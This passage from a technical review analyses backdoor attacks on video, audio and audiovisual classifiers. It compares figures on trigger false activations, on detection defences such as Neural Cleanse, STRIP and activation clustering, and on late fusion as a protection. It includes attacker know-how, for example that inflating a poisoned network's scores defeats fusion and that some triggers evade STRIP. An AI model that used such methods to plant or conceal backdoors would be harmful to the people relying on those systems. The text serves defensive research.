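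Later studies still found false activations, but fewer. In *BadDreamer*, a rider in blue activated the target behaviour in 34.2% of tests and a yellow bicycle in 39.9%. These rates are well below the 92.5% for the intended rider, but about twice the 18.8% at which a clean model erased that rider. Without clean-model rates for the two lookalikes, it is uncertain how many of their activations were due to the backdoor.

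*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of accidental activation in a face recognition backdoor meant to work only when one particular person wears the trigger. In a test with sunglasses as the trigger, the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time. Similar-looking objects on that person activated the backdoor 0.7% of the time, while other people wearing the real trigger activated it 13.9% of the time.

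For movements, the best evidence is indirect. NTU RGB+D includes a class of people crossing their hands in front, which makes up about one recording in 60. When Zheng's group used the same movement as a clean-label trigger, the attack succeeded on at least 64% of triggered recordings with Hyperformer. If the backdoor had activated equally often on the genuine hand-crossing class, clean accuracy would have fallen by about one percentage point, but it fell by only about 0.1. The network had apparently learned to distinguish the movement alone from the movement combined with another action. The genuine recordings, with their correct labels, probably helped in the same way as the glasses in Wenger's study.

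### Would a genuine fault work?

Hammoud's group tested only synthetic faults. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a backdoored video classifier on real lag, compression damage or camera blur.

The figures suggest that natural blur might not activate the backdoor. UCF-101 consists of ordinary web videos, many of them showing fast movement, so natural motion blur must be fairly common in it. If the network treated this blur as the trigger, clean accuracy should have fallen, but it was 93.97% with the blur backdoor and 93.95% without. The network probably learned something specific to the synthetic blur, such as its uniform strength or its sudden appearance in five frames. In that case, an attacker could still activate the backdoor by editing the video, but might not be able to do so by shaking the camera.

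An attacker who wants the backdoor to respond to genuine faults such as blur would have to accept more accidental activations and probably poison more clips. Suppose a training set has 10,000 clips and 2% of the clean ones contain blur that the network cannot tell from the trigger. With 10% of the dataset poisoned, 1,000 blurred clips carry the target label and 180 carry other labels, so blur predicts the target class 85% of the time. With 1% poisoned, 100 blurred clips carry the target label and 198 carry other labels, so blur predicts it only a third of the time. The network would then learn from the clean clips mostly to ignore blur.

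Accidental activation would be a worse problem for the natural sounds that Hammoud and colleagues suggest as triggers but do not test, such as clapping, breathing and birdsong. They recommend these sounds because they are common in recordings, but that is also why they are more likely to activate the backdoor by accident. Similarly, a driving model with a traffic cone as its trigger could fail at every set of roadworks. Such failures would expose a targeted attack, though they might suit an attacker who only wanted to make the system unreliable.

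Research on photographs has come closer to using unedited material. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a line of work, including *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022), that searches large image collections for objects that already appear alongside others. An attacker could use such an object as a trigger by changing labels, without editing any images. A comparable video study could collect clips with genuine faults from many classes, relabel some for training and keep the rest for testing. Running the test clips through both the backdoored model and a clean one would show how often a real fault activates the backdoor.

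## Whether defences built for images work on video

Most backdoor defences come from research on photographs. In tests on video classifiers, they caught many conspicuous triggers, such as patches and stripes, but missed most of the triggers that were faint or imitated video faults. Most of the evidence comes from three studies, which disagree about several defences, partly because their tests differed.

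| Study | Network | Altered training clips | Defences tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | I3D | 30% of the target class, labels correct | trigger reconstruction, spectral signatures |
| Li and colleagues | SlowFast | 20% of the whole dataset, labels changed | trigger reconstruction, activation clustering, STRIP, pruning, retraining |
| Hammoud and colleagues | I3D | 10% of the whole dataset, labels changed | activation clustering, STRIP, pruning |

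All three groups used UCF-101, except that Hammoud's group tested pruning on Kinetics-Sounds.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, PT-RED and TABOR try to work out the trigger from the model itself. They assume that a backdoor creates a shortcut, so that a small change can move any input into the target class, while reaching another class takes a larger one. For each class t, Neural Cleanse searches for a mask m and a pattern τ that minimise

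the average of −log p_t((1 − m) · x + m · τ), plus λ times the size of m,

over a set of clean inputs x. Here p_t is the model's probability for class t, and λ determines how strongly the search favours small masks. The defender then calculates an anomaly index for each class:

anomaly index = |mask size − median size| / typical distance from the median

Suppose the median mask covers 1,000 pixels and mask sizes typically differ from the median by 50. A class whose mask covers only 400 pixels has an index of 600/50, or 12. Defenders usually treat an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

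This search takes much more computation on video than on images. A pattern for one colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a separate pattern for each of 32 frames has 32 times as many, about 4.8 million. The defender must also run the video network at every step and repeat the search for every class. Hammoud and colleagues did not try the search because they judged that it would take too much computation. Li and colleagues searched only the first ten of UCF-101's 101 classes, which included the target class. The table gives the target class's anomaly index.

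| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | PT-RED | TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 134.1 | 13.5 | 7.2 |
| Blended image | 173.1 | 9.6 | 18.7 |
| Sine pattern | 269.2 | 2.3 | 15.5 |
| Warping | 166.7 | 23.5 | 120.6 |
| Per-frame frequency change | 3.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Li's Fourier trigger | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 |

Li and colleagues state that these methods detect every attack except the group's own, but TABOR's score of 1.9 for the per-frame frequency change is below the threshold of 2, and some other scores are only just above it. If the sizes followed a bell curve, about 18% of ordinary classes would score above 2 by the formula Li's group describes, or about 5% with the scaling factor statisticians usually add. The group reports no scores for a clean model or for the other nine classes, so it is hard to tell how unusual a score of 2.3 or 2.7 is.

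Li's group attributes its own trigger's low scores to the way the trigger spreads across the clip, but faintness may matter more. The per-frame frequency change does not depend on time, yet it had the next lowest scores from Neural Cleanse and TABOR, and both triggers change each pixel only slightly. The group also doesn't specify whether the search let the pattern vary between frames. If the pattern had to stay the same, the search could not have represented a trigger that exists only in changes over time. Testing a static trigger as faint as Li's would help separate the two explanations.

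Neural Cleanse also missed Zhao and colleagues' optimised patch, giving the backdoored model an anomaly index below 2. They explain that the patterns Neural Cleanse reconstructs affect the network in much the same way as their trigger, so the target class does not stand out. This explanation would apply equally to photographs, since it does not involve time.

A defender can make the search much smaller by guessing what kind of trigger to look for. Assuming the same pattern in every frame brings it back to 150,528 values but rules out temporal triggers. *Temporal Poisoning* instead searched over time in event-camera recordings, using just 16 factors that each strengthen or weaken one time step. This search found a concentrated burst, like that in the squeezed recordings, in all six combinations of dataset and network. A search for static patterns scored no higher than 0.47 on the three convolutional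 networks. The search over time is not yet a working detector, because the study did not compare its results across classes.

*UNICORN* (2023) searches for the type of transformation a trigger uses as well as its pattern. Its reconstructed triggers succeeded 95.60% of the time in its own tests, but Li and colleagues think it requires too much computation for video. They add that even a defender who knew the trigger was in the clip's frequencies would have an infinite range of frequencies to search. This overstates the difficulty, because a clip has only as many frequency components as pixel values. Li and colleagues' backdoor also responded to lower frequencies than the attacker had used, so a defender would not need to find the exact ones.

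Reconstructing triggers may also come to require less computation. *InverTune* (2025) reconstructs them for CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in a shared space. It searches in that space and typically finishes within a few hundred steps. The method could in principle be adapted to models that represent video and text in a shared space.

### Filtering the training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for poisoned examples in the features from a network's second-to-last layer. Activation clustering splits each class into two groups and treats the smaller one as poisoned if the two are distinct enough. The spectral signatures method finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and removes the examples that lie furthest along it. Both methods depend on poisoned examples being a minority of the class and differing from the rest of it.

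These are the results of activation clustering on UCF-101, in percent:

| Trigger | Poisoned clips caught (Hammoud) | Clean clips lost (Hammoud) | Poisoned clips caught (Li) | Clean clips lost (Li) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 33.8 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 9.8 |
| Sine pattern | 34.2 | 15.2 | 34.9 | 11.6 |
| Per-frame frequency change | 34.1 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 8.7 |
| Warping | – | – | 22.3 | 8.8 |
| Blended image | – | – | 0.0 | 7.8 |
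| Li's Fourier trigger | – | – | 0.0 | 9.0 |
| Frame lag | 0.0 | 13.1 | – | – |
| Motion blur | 0.0 | 12.8 | – | – |

The two groups' results agree for the sine pattern but not for the patch or the frequency change. The groups used different networks, and Li's group poisoned twice as large a share of the dataset. To implement the defence, Hammoud's group compared the clusters with clean test clips, while Li's group clustered only the target class.

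The high poisoning rates probably made both results worse. Relabelling 10% of UCF-101 adds roughly 950 poisoned clips to a target class of about 100, and relabelling 20% adds about 1,900, so most of the class is poisoned. A defence that always flags the smaller of two clusters flags at most half the class, so it could catch no more than about 55% of the poisoned clips in Hammoud's setting and 53% in Li's, and the clips it flags may well be clean. Anyone with access to the data could find the problem much more easily by counting labels, because the target class would be 10 or 20 times larger than the others.

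The spectral signatures defence did much better against the clean-label attack of Zhao and colleagues, where the poisoned clips were a minority. It removed 28 of the 30 poisoned clips. It removed 29 when the clips carried the optimised trigger but no perturbation, and 12 when they carried only the perturbation. The trigger therefore made most of the clips detectable, presumably because it strongly changes the network's features.

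Zhao's group objects that its attack still succeeds more than 40% of the time with under 1% of the data poisoned. If this means 1% of the whole dataset, it does not show that the two remaining poisoned clips would be enough for the attack to work, since the original 30 made up only 0.3% of the dataset. The group did not retrain a model on the filtered data, which would have settled the question.

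Spectral signatures is less reliable when the trigger changes timing. In *Temporal Poisoning*, it caught every squeezed recording on two of the three convolutional networks, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but did not consistently find the poison in the other four of the six combinations tested. Activation clustering caught no squeezed recordings in any of the six. Both methods used features averaged over time, which discards much of the information that distinguishes these recordings.

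### Blending suspect inputs

STRIP checks inputs while a model is in use by blending a suspect clip with many clean clips and measuring how much the model's predictions vary. Predictions for an ordinary clip should change depending on what it is blended with, but a clip with a strong trigger should keep producing the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) describes this as the general idea behind defences that modify inputs, since the modification should not change the model's answer if a trigger is present.

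The defender measures uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted probabilities, −Σ p_k log p_k. Entropy is close to 0 when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one class and about 4.6 when it spreads the probability evenly over 101 classes. STRIP flags clips whose average entropy is unusually low.

Li and colleagues set the threshold so that STRIP flagged 15% of clean clips. It then caught 93.5% of clips with a patch trigger, 96.8% with a blended image and 98.8% with a sine pattern. It caught only 24.5% of clips with warping, 24.9% with the per-frame frequency change and 25.7% with Li's own trigger. Flagging clips at random at the same rate would catch 15%, so STRIP was slightly better than guessing for these three triggers.

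Hammoud and colleagues found that both the patch and the frequency change produced much lower entropy than clean clips, while clips with imitation faults had entropy similar to that of clean clips. The result for the frequency change conflicts with Li's. Blending weakens a trigger, so STRIP works only if the backdoor still responds to the weakened version. Li's frequency change had a lower success rate than Hammoud's even before blending (83.4% against 99.34%), so blending could more easily stop it from working, although the different networks may also have contributed to the conflicting results. Hammoud's group shows the spread of entropies but gives no detection rate, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

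Defences can fail even when the backdoor is strong. In Li's test, warping succeeded 95.3% of the time, yet STRIP caught only a quarter of the warped clips. Warping, blur and lag alter what is already in a clip instead of adding a separate pattern, so mixing in another clip may hide them. *Temporal Poisoning* reports a similar result for triggers that change timing. Even when STRIP preserved the order of events during blending, it caught no more than 2% of triggered recordings in almost every test, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

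The false-alarm rate in Li's test would also be a problem in practice. Suppose a site receives 10,000 clips, ten of which carry a patch. STRIP would catch about nine of the ten but would also flag about 1,500 clean clips, so fewer than one alarm in 150 would be genuine.

### Pruning and retraining

Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean clips through the model and removes the least active neurons. Fine-pruning, the best-known version, then retrains the model briefly to recover accuracy lost in pruning.

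Hammoud and colleagues found that pruning failed against both image triggers and triggers that imitate video faults. Clean accuracy fell to random guessing while attack success stayed very high. *Temporal Poisoning* suggests that pruning fails against clean-label attacks because the network learns the trigger with the same neurons it uses for clean examples. In its tests on spiking networks, pruning reduced attack success by at most 28 points, and the larger reductions varied widely between training runs.

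Li and colleagues tested pruning alongside other ways of repairing a model. In distillation, the defender first makes a copy of the model that they trust, then trains the backdoored model to imitate the copy's intermediate layers on clean clips. In another method, the defender adds a reconstructed trigger to clean clips and retrains the model on them with their correct labels, so that it learns to ignore the trigger. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, in percent.

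| Trigger | No defence | Pruning | Distillation | Retraining with reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 83.5 / 98.6 | 83.0 / 61.7 | 82.2 / 98.3 | 77.4 / 49.3 |
| Blended image | 83.3 / 99.4 | 83.1 / 92.9 | 64.5 / 99.9 | 77.8 / 84.9 |
| Sine pattern | 83.8 / 99.9 | 83.4 / 96.8 | 80.1 / 99.9 | 80.8 / 22.9 |
| Warping | 82.0 / 95.3 | 80.8 / 89.7 | 80.5 / 2.1 | 80.8 / 1.1 |
| Per-frame frequency change | 76.6 / 83.4 | 79.7 / 8.0 | 83.1 / 1.2 | 75.8 / 0.7 |
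| Li's Fourier trigger | 81.0 / 97.9 | 80.8 / 86.8 | 75.4 / 86.1 | 81.0 / 97.9 |

Warping and the frequency change escaped STRIP but were the easiest to remove, so a backdoor can be easy to remove even when its trigger is hard to detect. Li's trigger resisted both detection and removal, but the last figure in its row may not come from a real test. Retraining changed the figures for every other attack but left Li's clean accuracy and attack success exactly the same. The group may have copied the original figures after reconstruction failed to flag the target class.

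Pruning reduced the frequency backdoor to 8.0% in Li's test, which seems to contradict Hammoud's finding, but the two groups pruned differently. Li's group removed the 10% of neurons in one layer that seemed most closely linked to the backdoor, while Hammoud's group removed the least active neurons until the model stopped working. They also used different networks and datasets. Li's frequency backdoor was unusually weak before pruning and had lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Pruning recovered three of those points, which suggests that the removed neurons had been interfering with normal classification.

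Li's group also tested DBD, a defence that changes how the model is trained. DBD first trains most of the network without labels, so that it can't learn from false labels to link the trigger with the target class. Clean accuracy fell to between 22% and 47%, and four of the six attacks still succeeded more than 97% of the time. This was a weak test of DBD, because the group shortened the method to save computing time. In the label-free stage, the network learned to recognise how far a video had been rotated, but it trained for only five passes through the data. The group also left out the final stage, which retrains the model on the examples whose labels seem most reliable.

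Repair has also failed on newer models that do more than classify. *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* put a backdoor triggered by a static patch into SAM2, a Meta model that outlines an object throughout a video after the user marks it. Retraining on clean data equal to 10% of the dataset raised attack success from 93.0% to 97.8% when the user marked the object with a point, and from 92.2% to 98.4% with a box. When the user supplied a full outline, success fell from 48.3% to 44.1%, although the paper describes this as an increase too. Pruning, spectral signatures and PGBD, a newer defence that adjusts a model's internal activations, never lowered attack success by six points or more, and STRIP did not lower it at all.

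### Defences that look at time

As of early December 2026, few, if any, published backdoor defences appear to be designed for ordinary video classifiers. The closest is the detector in *Temporal Poisoning*, which works on event-camera recordings. It calculates the share of a recording's events in each of 16 time steps, then compares this profile with those of clean recordings using five measures, including how concentrated the events are and how far the profile has shifted in time. With 1% false alarms, the detector caught all the squeezed and early recordings and 93% to 94% of the rotated ones. It needs little compute because it does not have to run the model.

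However, these measures were chosen to suit the study's own triggers, and the study did not test the detector against an attacker trying to avoid it. For instance, swapping two time steps with similar numbers of events would barely change the profile. Detection would also be harder on ordinary video, which has less regular timing.

Defences against adversarial examples offer two other ideas. Mumcu and Yilmaz (2024), in *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models*, compare the video classifier's answer with the similarity scores that a separate vision-language model gives the same clip. Their detector's AUC was at least 0.837 in all 16 tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same comparison might expose a backdoor that labels a violin clip "shaving", unless the second model has the same backdoor. The paper also describes Shuffle, which randomly reorders frames before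 classification. Shuffle would stop only backdoor triggers that depend on frame order, and it could make actions harder to recognise.

Giving the classifier information about motion may help a little. Zhao and colleagues tested a system with one network for images and another for optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture moves between frames. With 70% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 68.5% of the time against the image network, 15.2% against the motion network and 54.7% when the system averaged the two. The attacker had optimised the trigger only for the image network, so a trigger optimised for both might succeed more often.

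Detectors for video generators have to find the attack in the generated video. *BadVideo* (2025), an attack on text-to-video models, can hide unwanted content in changes over time, which checks of individual frames are likely to miss. In a test on 50 clean and 50 backdoored videos, detection caught 18% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones, which is worse than chance. Detection remained poor when a large multimodal model inspected more frames, and the computation required rose quickly.

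*BadAction* tested two detectors designed for diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators. With false alarms limited to 5%, T2IShield caught 50 of 100 backdoored samples and UFID caught 18.

### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would first match each defence to a realistic defender. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* notes that suitable defences depend on what the defender can access and at which stage they act. A user who outsources training to a malicious company can prune the finished model or run STRIP, but can't filter poisoned data the company withholds. Someone who collects videos and trains a model in-house can use all three methods.

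The triggers should also be equally effective before any defence is applied. Otherwise, a defence may look good only because the backdoor was weak, as may have happened with Li's frequency change. Tests should poison a few dozen clips as well as 10% or 20% of the dataset, because clustering may fail at high rates for reasons that have little to do with video. Each defence should also be tested on clean models, to measure false alarms, and on several training runs. In two of the six combinations in *Temporal Poisoning*, activation clustering seemed to detect the early recordings, but the result depended on one run out of three.

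The hardest part of the test would use attackers who know the defence. An attacker who expects STRIP could choose a trigger that disappears when clips are blended, as warping seems to do already. Defences that repair models need a further check, because low attack success with the original trigger does not prove that the backdoor is gone. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) searched for new versions of the trigger that would work on repaired image models. These raised attack success by an average of 76.94% when the attacker had full access to the repaired model, and by 42.95% when the attacker could only query it. With full access, success came close to its level before the repair. An equivalent test for video would let the attacker adjust the trigger's timing as well as its appearance after the repair.

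## Whether one poisoned input is enough in audiovisual classifiers

An audiovisual classifier also uses the soundtrack, which a trigger in the frames does not affect. If the frames of a violin clip carry a trigger for "shaving", the sound is still evidence of a violin. Hammoud and colleagues, in what they present as the first study of audiovisual backdoors in action recognition, nevertheless state in their abstract that attacking a single modality is enough for a high success rate. They repeat this in the 2024 workshop version. Their results support the claim for early fusion, where one classifier works on the joined features of both inputs, but much less for late fusion, where the system combines the scores of two separate networks.

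### Triggers in the soundtrack

According to Hammoud and colleagues, earlier sound triggers either left obvious marks in the spectrogram or used frequencies below 20 Hz or above 20 kHz, which people can't hear but which systems usually filter out before the sound reaches the network. Their own two triggers use frequencies people can hear, but at low volume. One is a steady 800 Hz tone and the other is a band of noise between 5 and 6 kHz. They describe both as inaudible and invisible in the spectrogram, but they report no listening test and do not give the volume.

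The group trained the sound network, a small image classifier called ResNet-18, from scratch on spectrograms from Kinetics-Sounds. Without a backdoor, it named the right action in only 49.21% of clips. With the tone as the trigger, clean accuracy was 47.21% and the attack succeeded 96.36% of the time. With the noise, clean accuracy was 47.61% and the attack succeeded 95.96% of the time.

A network that misclassifies half of ordinary clips can still detect a trigger tone almost every time, because the tone has the same frequency in every poisoned clip. Recognizing actions by sound is much harder, because the sound of one action varies greatly between recordings and some actions sound alike.

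Newer research on audio-only models has found a wider range of triggers. *Hidden in the Noise* (2025) planted backdoors in language models that take spoken input. Background noise and speaking speed worked as triggers more than 90% of the time on average, while changes in volume had little effect. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) attacked HuBERT, a model that turns speech into features for other systems to use. One of its triggers was a beep followed by a bark, and the reverse order did not activate the backdoor. A sequence like this should activate a backdoor by accident less often than a single common sound such as clapping.

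### Joining the two networks

Hammoud and colleagues built their audiovisual models from video and sound networks they had already trained, some with backdoors and some without, which they combined by early or late fusion. Early fusion required them to train a new classifier on the combined features.

The table gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate, both in percent. Rows with a video trigger show the range across eight triggers: the five image triggers and three imitation faults from the group's earlier tests.

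| Trigger | Late fusion | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.25 / – | 84.72 / – |
| Tone only | 81.74 / 70.98 | 83.48 / 92.23 |
| Noise only | 80.96 / 77.91 | 83.94 / 93.72 |
| Video only | 77.33–79.79 / 63.41–75.06 | 86.08–87.50 / 98.19–99.81 |
| Video and tone | 78.24–80.76 / 99.48–99.94 | 83.55–85.10 / 99.81–100 |
| Video and noise | 77.33–79.99 / 99.29–100 | 84.65–85.95 / 99.87–100 |

Under early fusion, one trigger is enough, and adding a sound trigger to a video trigger raises the success rate by less than two percentage points. Under late fusion, the second trigger adds between 24 and 37 points. The abstract's claim is therefore too broad, though the paper's conclusion includes the qualification that late fusion can weaken an attack on one modality. Still, an attack that works on two out of three clips is a serious problem for most uses.

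As in the group's tests on video alone, small differences in clean accuracy mean little. Every early-fusion model with a backdoored video network and a clean sound network was 1.4 to 2.8 points more accurate than the model with no backdoor.

### Did the early-fusion classifier see the trigger in training?

Hammoud and colleagues do not say whether the classifier that combines the features was itself trained on poisoned examples, and their supplement gives training settings only for the video networks. The answer affects how far the early-fusion results apply. If the classifier was trained on poisoned clips with the target label, it could learn directly to follow whichever input carried the trigger. A user who downloads a backdoored video network and trains the rest on clean data would face a different and possibly weaker attack.

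The results with sound triggers suggest that the classifier was trained on poisoned examples. On clean clips, the video features are far more informative than the sound features, so a classifier trained only on clean clips should rely mostly on the video. It would then be hard for a sound trigger to override clean frames, yet sound triggers succeeded more than 92% of the time.

Overfitting is another possible explanation. A network usually performs much better on the clips it trained on than on new ones. If the new classifier was trained on the same clips, the sound features would have looked more reliable than they were, and the classifier could have given them too much weight. Training it again on clean clips alone, with the backdoored networks left unchanged, would distinguish between the two explanations.

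Han, Wu and colleagues (2024) provide independent evidence from speech recognition for systems that train on poisoned data throughout. In *Backdooring Multimodal Learning*, they attacked a model that transcribes speech from sound and lip movements. The model uses early fusion, joining the features of both inputs before passing them through a transformer. The visual trigger was a white square, five pixels wide, in the corner of the lip region. The sound trigger was a recording of "Hi, Siri" played over the first second. An attack counted as successful if the word "consider" appeared in the transcript.

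Each row below shows a separate set of models, trained and tested with the same kind of trigger. The columns give the share of the whole dataset that was poisoned, and the cells give attack success rates in percent.

| Trigger | 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 57.85 | 94.55 | 95.38 | 94.18 |
| Video only | 88.17 | 94.64 | 94.36 | 95.84 |
| Both | 91.22 | 93.16 | 93.90 | 95.84 |

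The training set has 45,839 clips, so poisoning 0.1% of them means poisoning about 46. At that rate, either trigger alone worked about as well as both together. This result supports Hammoud's finding, using a different task and far fewer poisoned clips.

The attacker has to train the model with the same trigger they will use later. When Han and colleagues put both triggers in every poisoned clip at a 0.5% poisoning rate, the video trigger alone succeeded only 0.65% of the time and the sound trigger alone 6.47%. Hammoud's group avoided this problem by planting each backdoor in a separate network.

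One trigger may also be less effective with other combinations of inputs. *Object-Level Backdoor Attacks in RGB-T Semantic Segmentation with Cross-Modality Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes an attack on a model that outlines objects in images from a colour camera and a thermal camera. Jiao and colleagues found that fixed triggers designed for one camera limited their attack, so they optimised triggers for both cameras together.

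### How a clean network can outvote a poisoned one

Gong, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Negative Learning*, write late fusion as a weighted sum. If the video network gives class k the score v_k and the sound network gives it a_k, the combined score is

s_k = w_v · v_k + w_a · a_k

where the weights w_v and w_a add up to 1. With equal weights, this produces the same label as simply adding the scores.

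Suppose a violin clip contains an audio trigger for "shaving", and the video network is clean. The table compares the outcomes when the picture is clear and when it is dark.

| Scores | Violin (correct) | Shaving (target) | Cello |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network, with trigger | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Video network, clear picture | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total, clear picture** | **13** | **9** | **3** |
| Video network, dark picture | 5 | 1 | 4 |
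| **Total, dark picture** | **6** | **10** | **4** |

The sound network prefers "shaving" to "violin" by 8 points. With a clear picture, the video network prefers "violin" by 12, so the attack fails. With a dark picture, its lead is only 4, and the attack succeeds. In general, the target class beats the correct class if

w_a · (a_target − a_correct) > w_v · (v_correct − v_target)

and it must also beat every other class.

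This shows how an attack can succeed through a sound network that is inaccurate on clean clips. On the same clip without the trigger, the sound network might give "violin" 2 points, "shaving" 1 and "cello" 3. Its answer is wrong, but the scores are so close that a clear picture easily corrects it. The trigger gives the target class a large lead, and the attack depends on the size of that lead, which clean accuracy does not measure.

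In Hammoud's experiment, video triggers succeeded 68% of the time on average under late fusion, less often than either sound trigger. The clean sound network therefore blocked more attacks than the clean video network, although it was much less accurate. The size of the scores may also explain this result, since the sound network probably gave high scores even when it was wrong. Adding it to the clean video network lowered accuracy from 81.41% to 80.25%, so it must sometimes have changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

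A confident mistake by the network that doesn't receive the trigger can also block an attack. Suppose the trigger is in the frames of a violin video and the target label is "shaving". The video network scores "violin", "shaving" and "cello" 1, 9 and 0, while the sound network misclassifies the violin as a cello and scores them 2, 0 and 11. When the scores are added, "cello" beats "shaving" by 11 points to 9, so the attack fails but the label is still wrong. Hammoud and colleagues report how often the fused model gave the target label but not how often it gave the right one, so the success rates under late fusion understate how often the trigger caused an error.

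### Colour frames and optical flow

Zhao and colleagues tested a system in 2020 that also used a form of late fusion, averaging the outputs of a colour-frame network and an optical-flow network. The attack succeeded 68.5% of the time against the colour network and 54.7% against the combined system, or about four fifths as often. Hammoud's video triggers succeeded at least 95% of the time without sound, and about two thirds as often when sound was added.

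However, the trigger also affected the flow network's input, because Zhao and colleagues added it to the frames before calculating the flow from them, in both training and testing. The patch changes from frame to frame, so it creates apparent movement in its corner of the picture.

Optical flow is a weaker safeguard than sound because an attacker who alters the frames always has some influence over the flow, but none over a separately recorded soundtrack. The fused system in this test was still harder to attack than the colour network alone.

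### Late fusion as a defence

Hammoud and colleagues suggest that a user could outsource the training of only the most expensive network, train the others in-house and combine them by late fusion. For video with sound, the user would outsource the video network and train the smaller sound network in-house. In their tests, this would have reduced the success rate of a video trigger from 98–100% under early fusion to 63–75%.

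This protection lowers accuracy. Late fusion was 4.5 points less accurate than early fusion without any backdoor, and 6.4 to 10.2 points less accurate when the video network was backdoored, which is the case the defence is meant for. The late-fusion models were also less accurate than a video network alone, so the only reason to add sound would be security. A better sound network would probably reduce the accuracy loss and block more attacks, but nobody appears to have tested this.

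The defence depends on the second network being clean. This is plausible when a user outsources only one network, but much less so when the attacker poisons the training videos, because both networks would then learn from the same files. The attacker could put one trigger in the frames and another in the sound. With both triggers present, late fusion failed on more than 99% of clips.

A malicious trainer could also defeat the defence by returning a network with inflated scores. Multiplying all its scores by ten changes none of its labels, so the network would still pass the user's accuracy test. In the fused system, however, a lead of 8 points would become 80, which the clean network could rarely overturn. The user might not notice, because the fused accuracy would approach that of the video network alone, which in Hammoud's clean models was slightly higher than the fused accuracy.

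Converting the scores to probabilities before averaging them does not solve the problem. If the poisoned network gives the target class a probability of 0.999, the clean network can prevent the attack only if it is at least as certain of another class. Gong and colleagues also describe systems that change the weights from clip to clip, in some cases according to each network's confidence. Weighting by confidence could make a system easier to attack, because the trigger makes the poisoned network very confident.

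Gong and colleagues prove a guarantee for late fusion against small changes to the input, which also shows why a backdoor is difficult to outvote. Let ξ be a network's lead for the correct class over its closest rival in the combined scores, and let τ be the most that this lead can change per unit of change in the input. For two networks, any change that alters the combined label must have a size of at least

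(w₁ξ₁ + w₂ξ₂) / √((w₁τ₁)² + (w₂τ₂)²)

With equal weights, leads of 8 and 2, and τ = 1 for both networks, the guaranteed distance is about 7.1. A backdoored network has a large τ because it reacts strongly to a faint trigger. If one τ rises to 100, the guaranteed distance falls to 0.1, even though the network's leads on ordinary clips have not changed.

The attacker may also be able to weaken the clean network's evidence. Someone who submits a video controls its soundtrack and could replace the violin music with silence or the sound of an electric razor, without needing a backdoor in the sound network. Hammoud's group left the original sound in place when it tested video triggers, so its figures may overstate how well the defence works.

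Adding more clean inputs should help, as Hammoud and colleagues suggest, provided each one has its own vote. With three networks and a majority vote, two clean networks that agree can outvote a poisoned one, however confident it is. Joining features does not offer the same protection. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* tested systems with three inputs against adversarial examples in one of them. Standard fusion methods were vulnerable even when the other two inputs were enough for a correct answer.

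With only two networks, a majority vote can't settle a disagreement, but the system could flag the clip for a person to check. *SoundBreak* (2026), which attacks models that combine sound, video and text by making adversarial changes to the sound alone, recommends defences that enforce consistency between inputs. Such a check would be impractical with Hammoud's networks because they must disagree on at least 32% of ordinary clips. The clean sound network is right on 49.21% of clips and the clean video network on 81.41%, so they can agree on the right answer for at most 49.21% of clips and on a wrong one for at most 18.59%.

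Late fusion is also hard to apply to newer multimodal models. A language model that accepts images and sound processes them together with the text, so there are no separate class scores to combine. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that inputs in one modality could often activate a backdoor planted through another. A user could run such a model once with only the frames and once with only the sound, then compare the answers. This would roughly double the computation and would not work for questions that require both, such as which person on screen is speaking.

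There is little recent evidence on audiovisual classifiers. Nearly all the sound backdoors that Wen and colleagues list in their 2025 survey are attacks on speech systems, and only the studies by Hammoud's and Han's groups combine sound with video. *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (2025), a survey for practitioners, also cites Han's study for attacks that combine the two. As of early December 2026, no later study appears to have repeated Hammoud's comparison of early and late fusion, so that comparison rests on one dataset and one pair of network designs.

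## Which input controls the output when several carry triggers

An attacker who can alter several inputs may put a trigger in each of them. In experiments, the resulting backdoor has sometimes responded only to the combination of triggers and sometimes to the trigger in one modality alone, depending largely on the content of the training examples. When every poisoned example has a trigger in both the picture and the text, models usually learn to respond to the text alone.

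### A backdoor with two keys

In *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering*, Walmer, Sikka and colleagues (2021) attacked models that choose an answer to a question about a picture. The trigger in the picture is a square patch in the centre, a tenth as wide as the picture's shorter side. The trigger in the question is the word "consider" at the start. The model should answer "wallet" when both triggers are present, whatever the picture shows, and answer normally when only one is.

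The second trigger is meant to prevent accidental activation, the main weakness of natural triggers. If one question in 1,000 happened to start with the trigger word and one picture in 1,000 contained something like the patch, about one question-picture pair in a million would have both, assuming they are independent. This protection exists only if the model requires both triggers, and getting it to do so was the main difficulty.

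An object detector marks 36 regions of the picture and gives the answering network a list of numbers describing each one. In this threat model, the attacker trains the answering network but can't change the detector, which comes from a trusted third party. Because the detector wasn't trained to detect the patch, its descriptions may distort the patch or leave it out. The trigger word, by contrast, always reaches the answering network as the same token.

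### Why the model relies on the word

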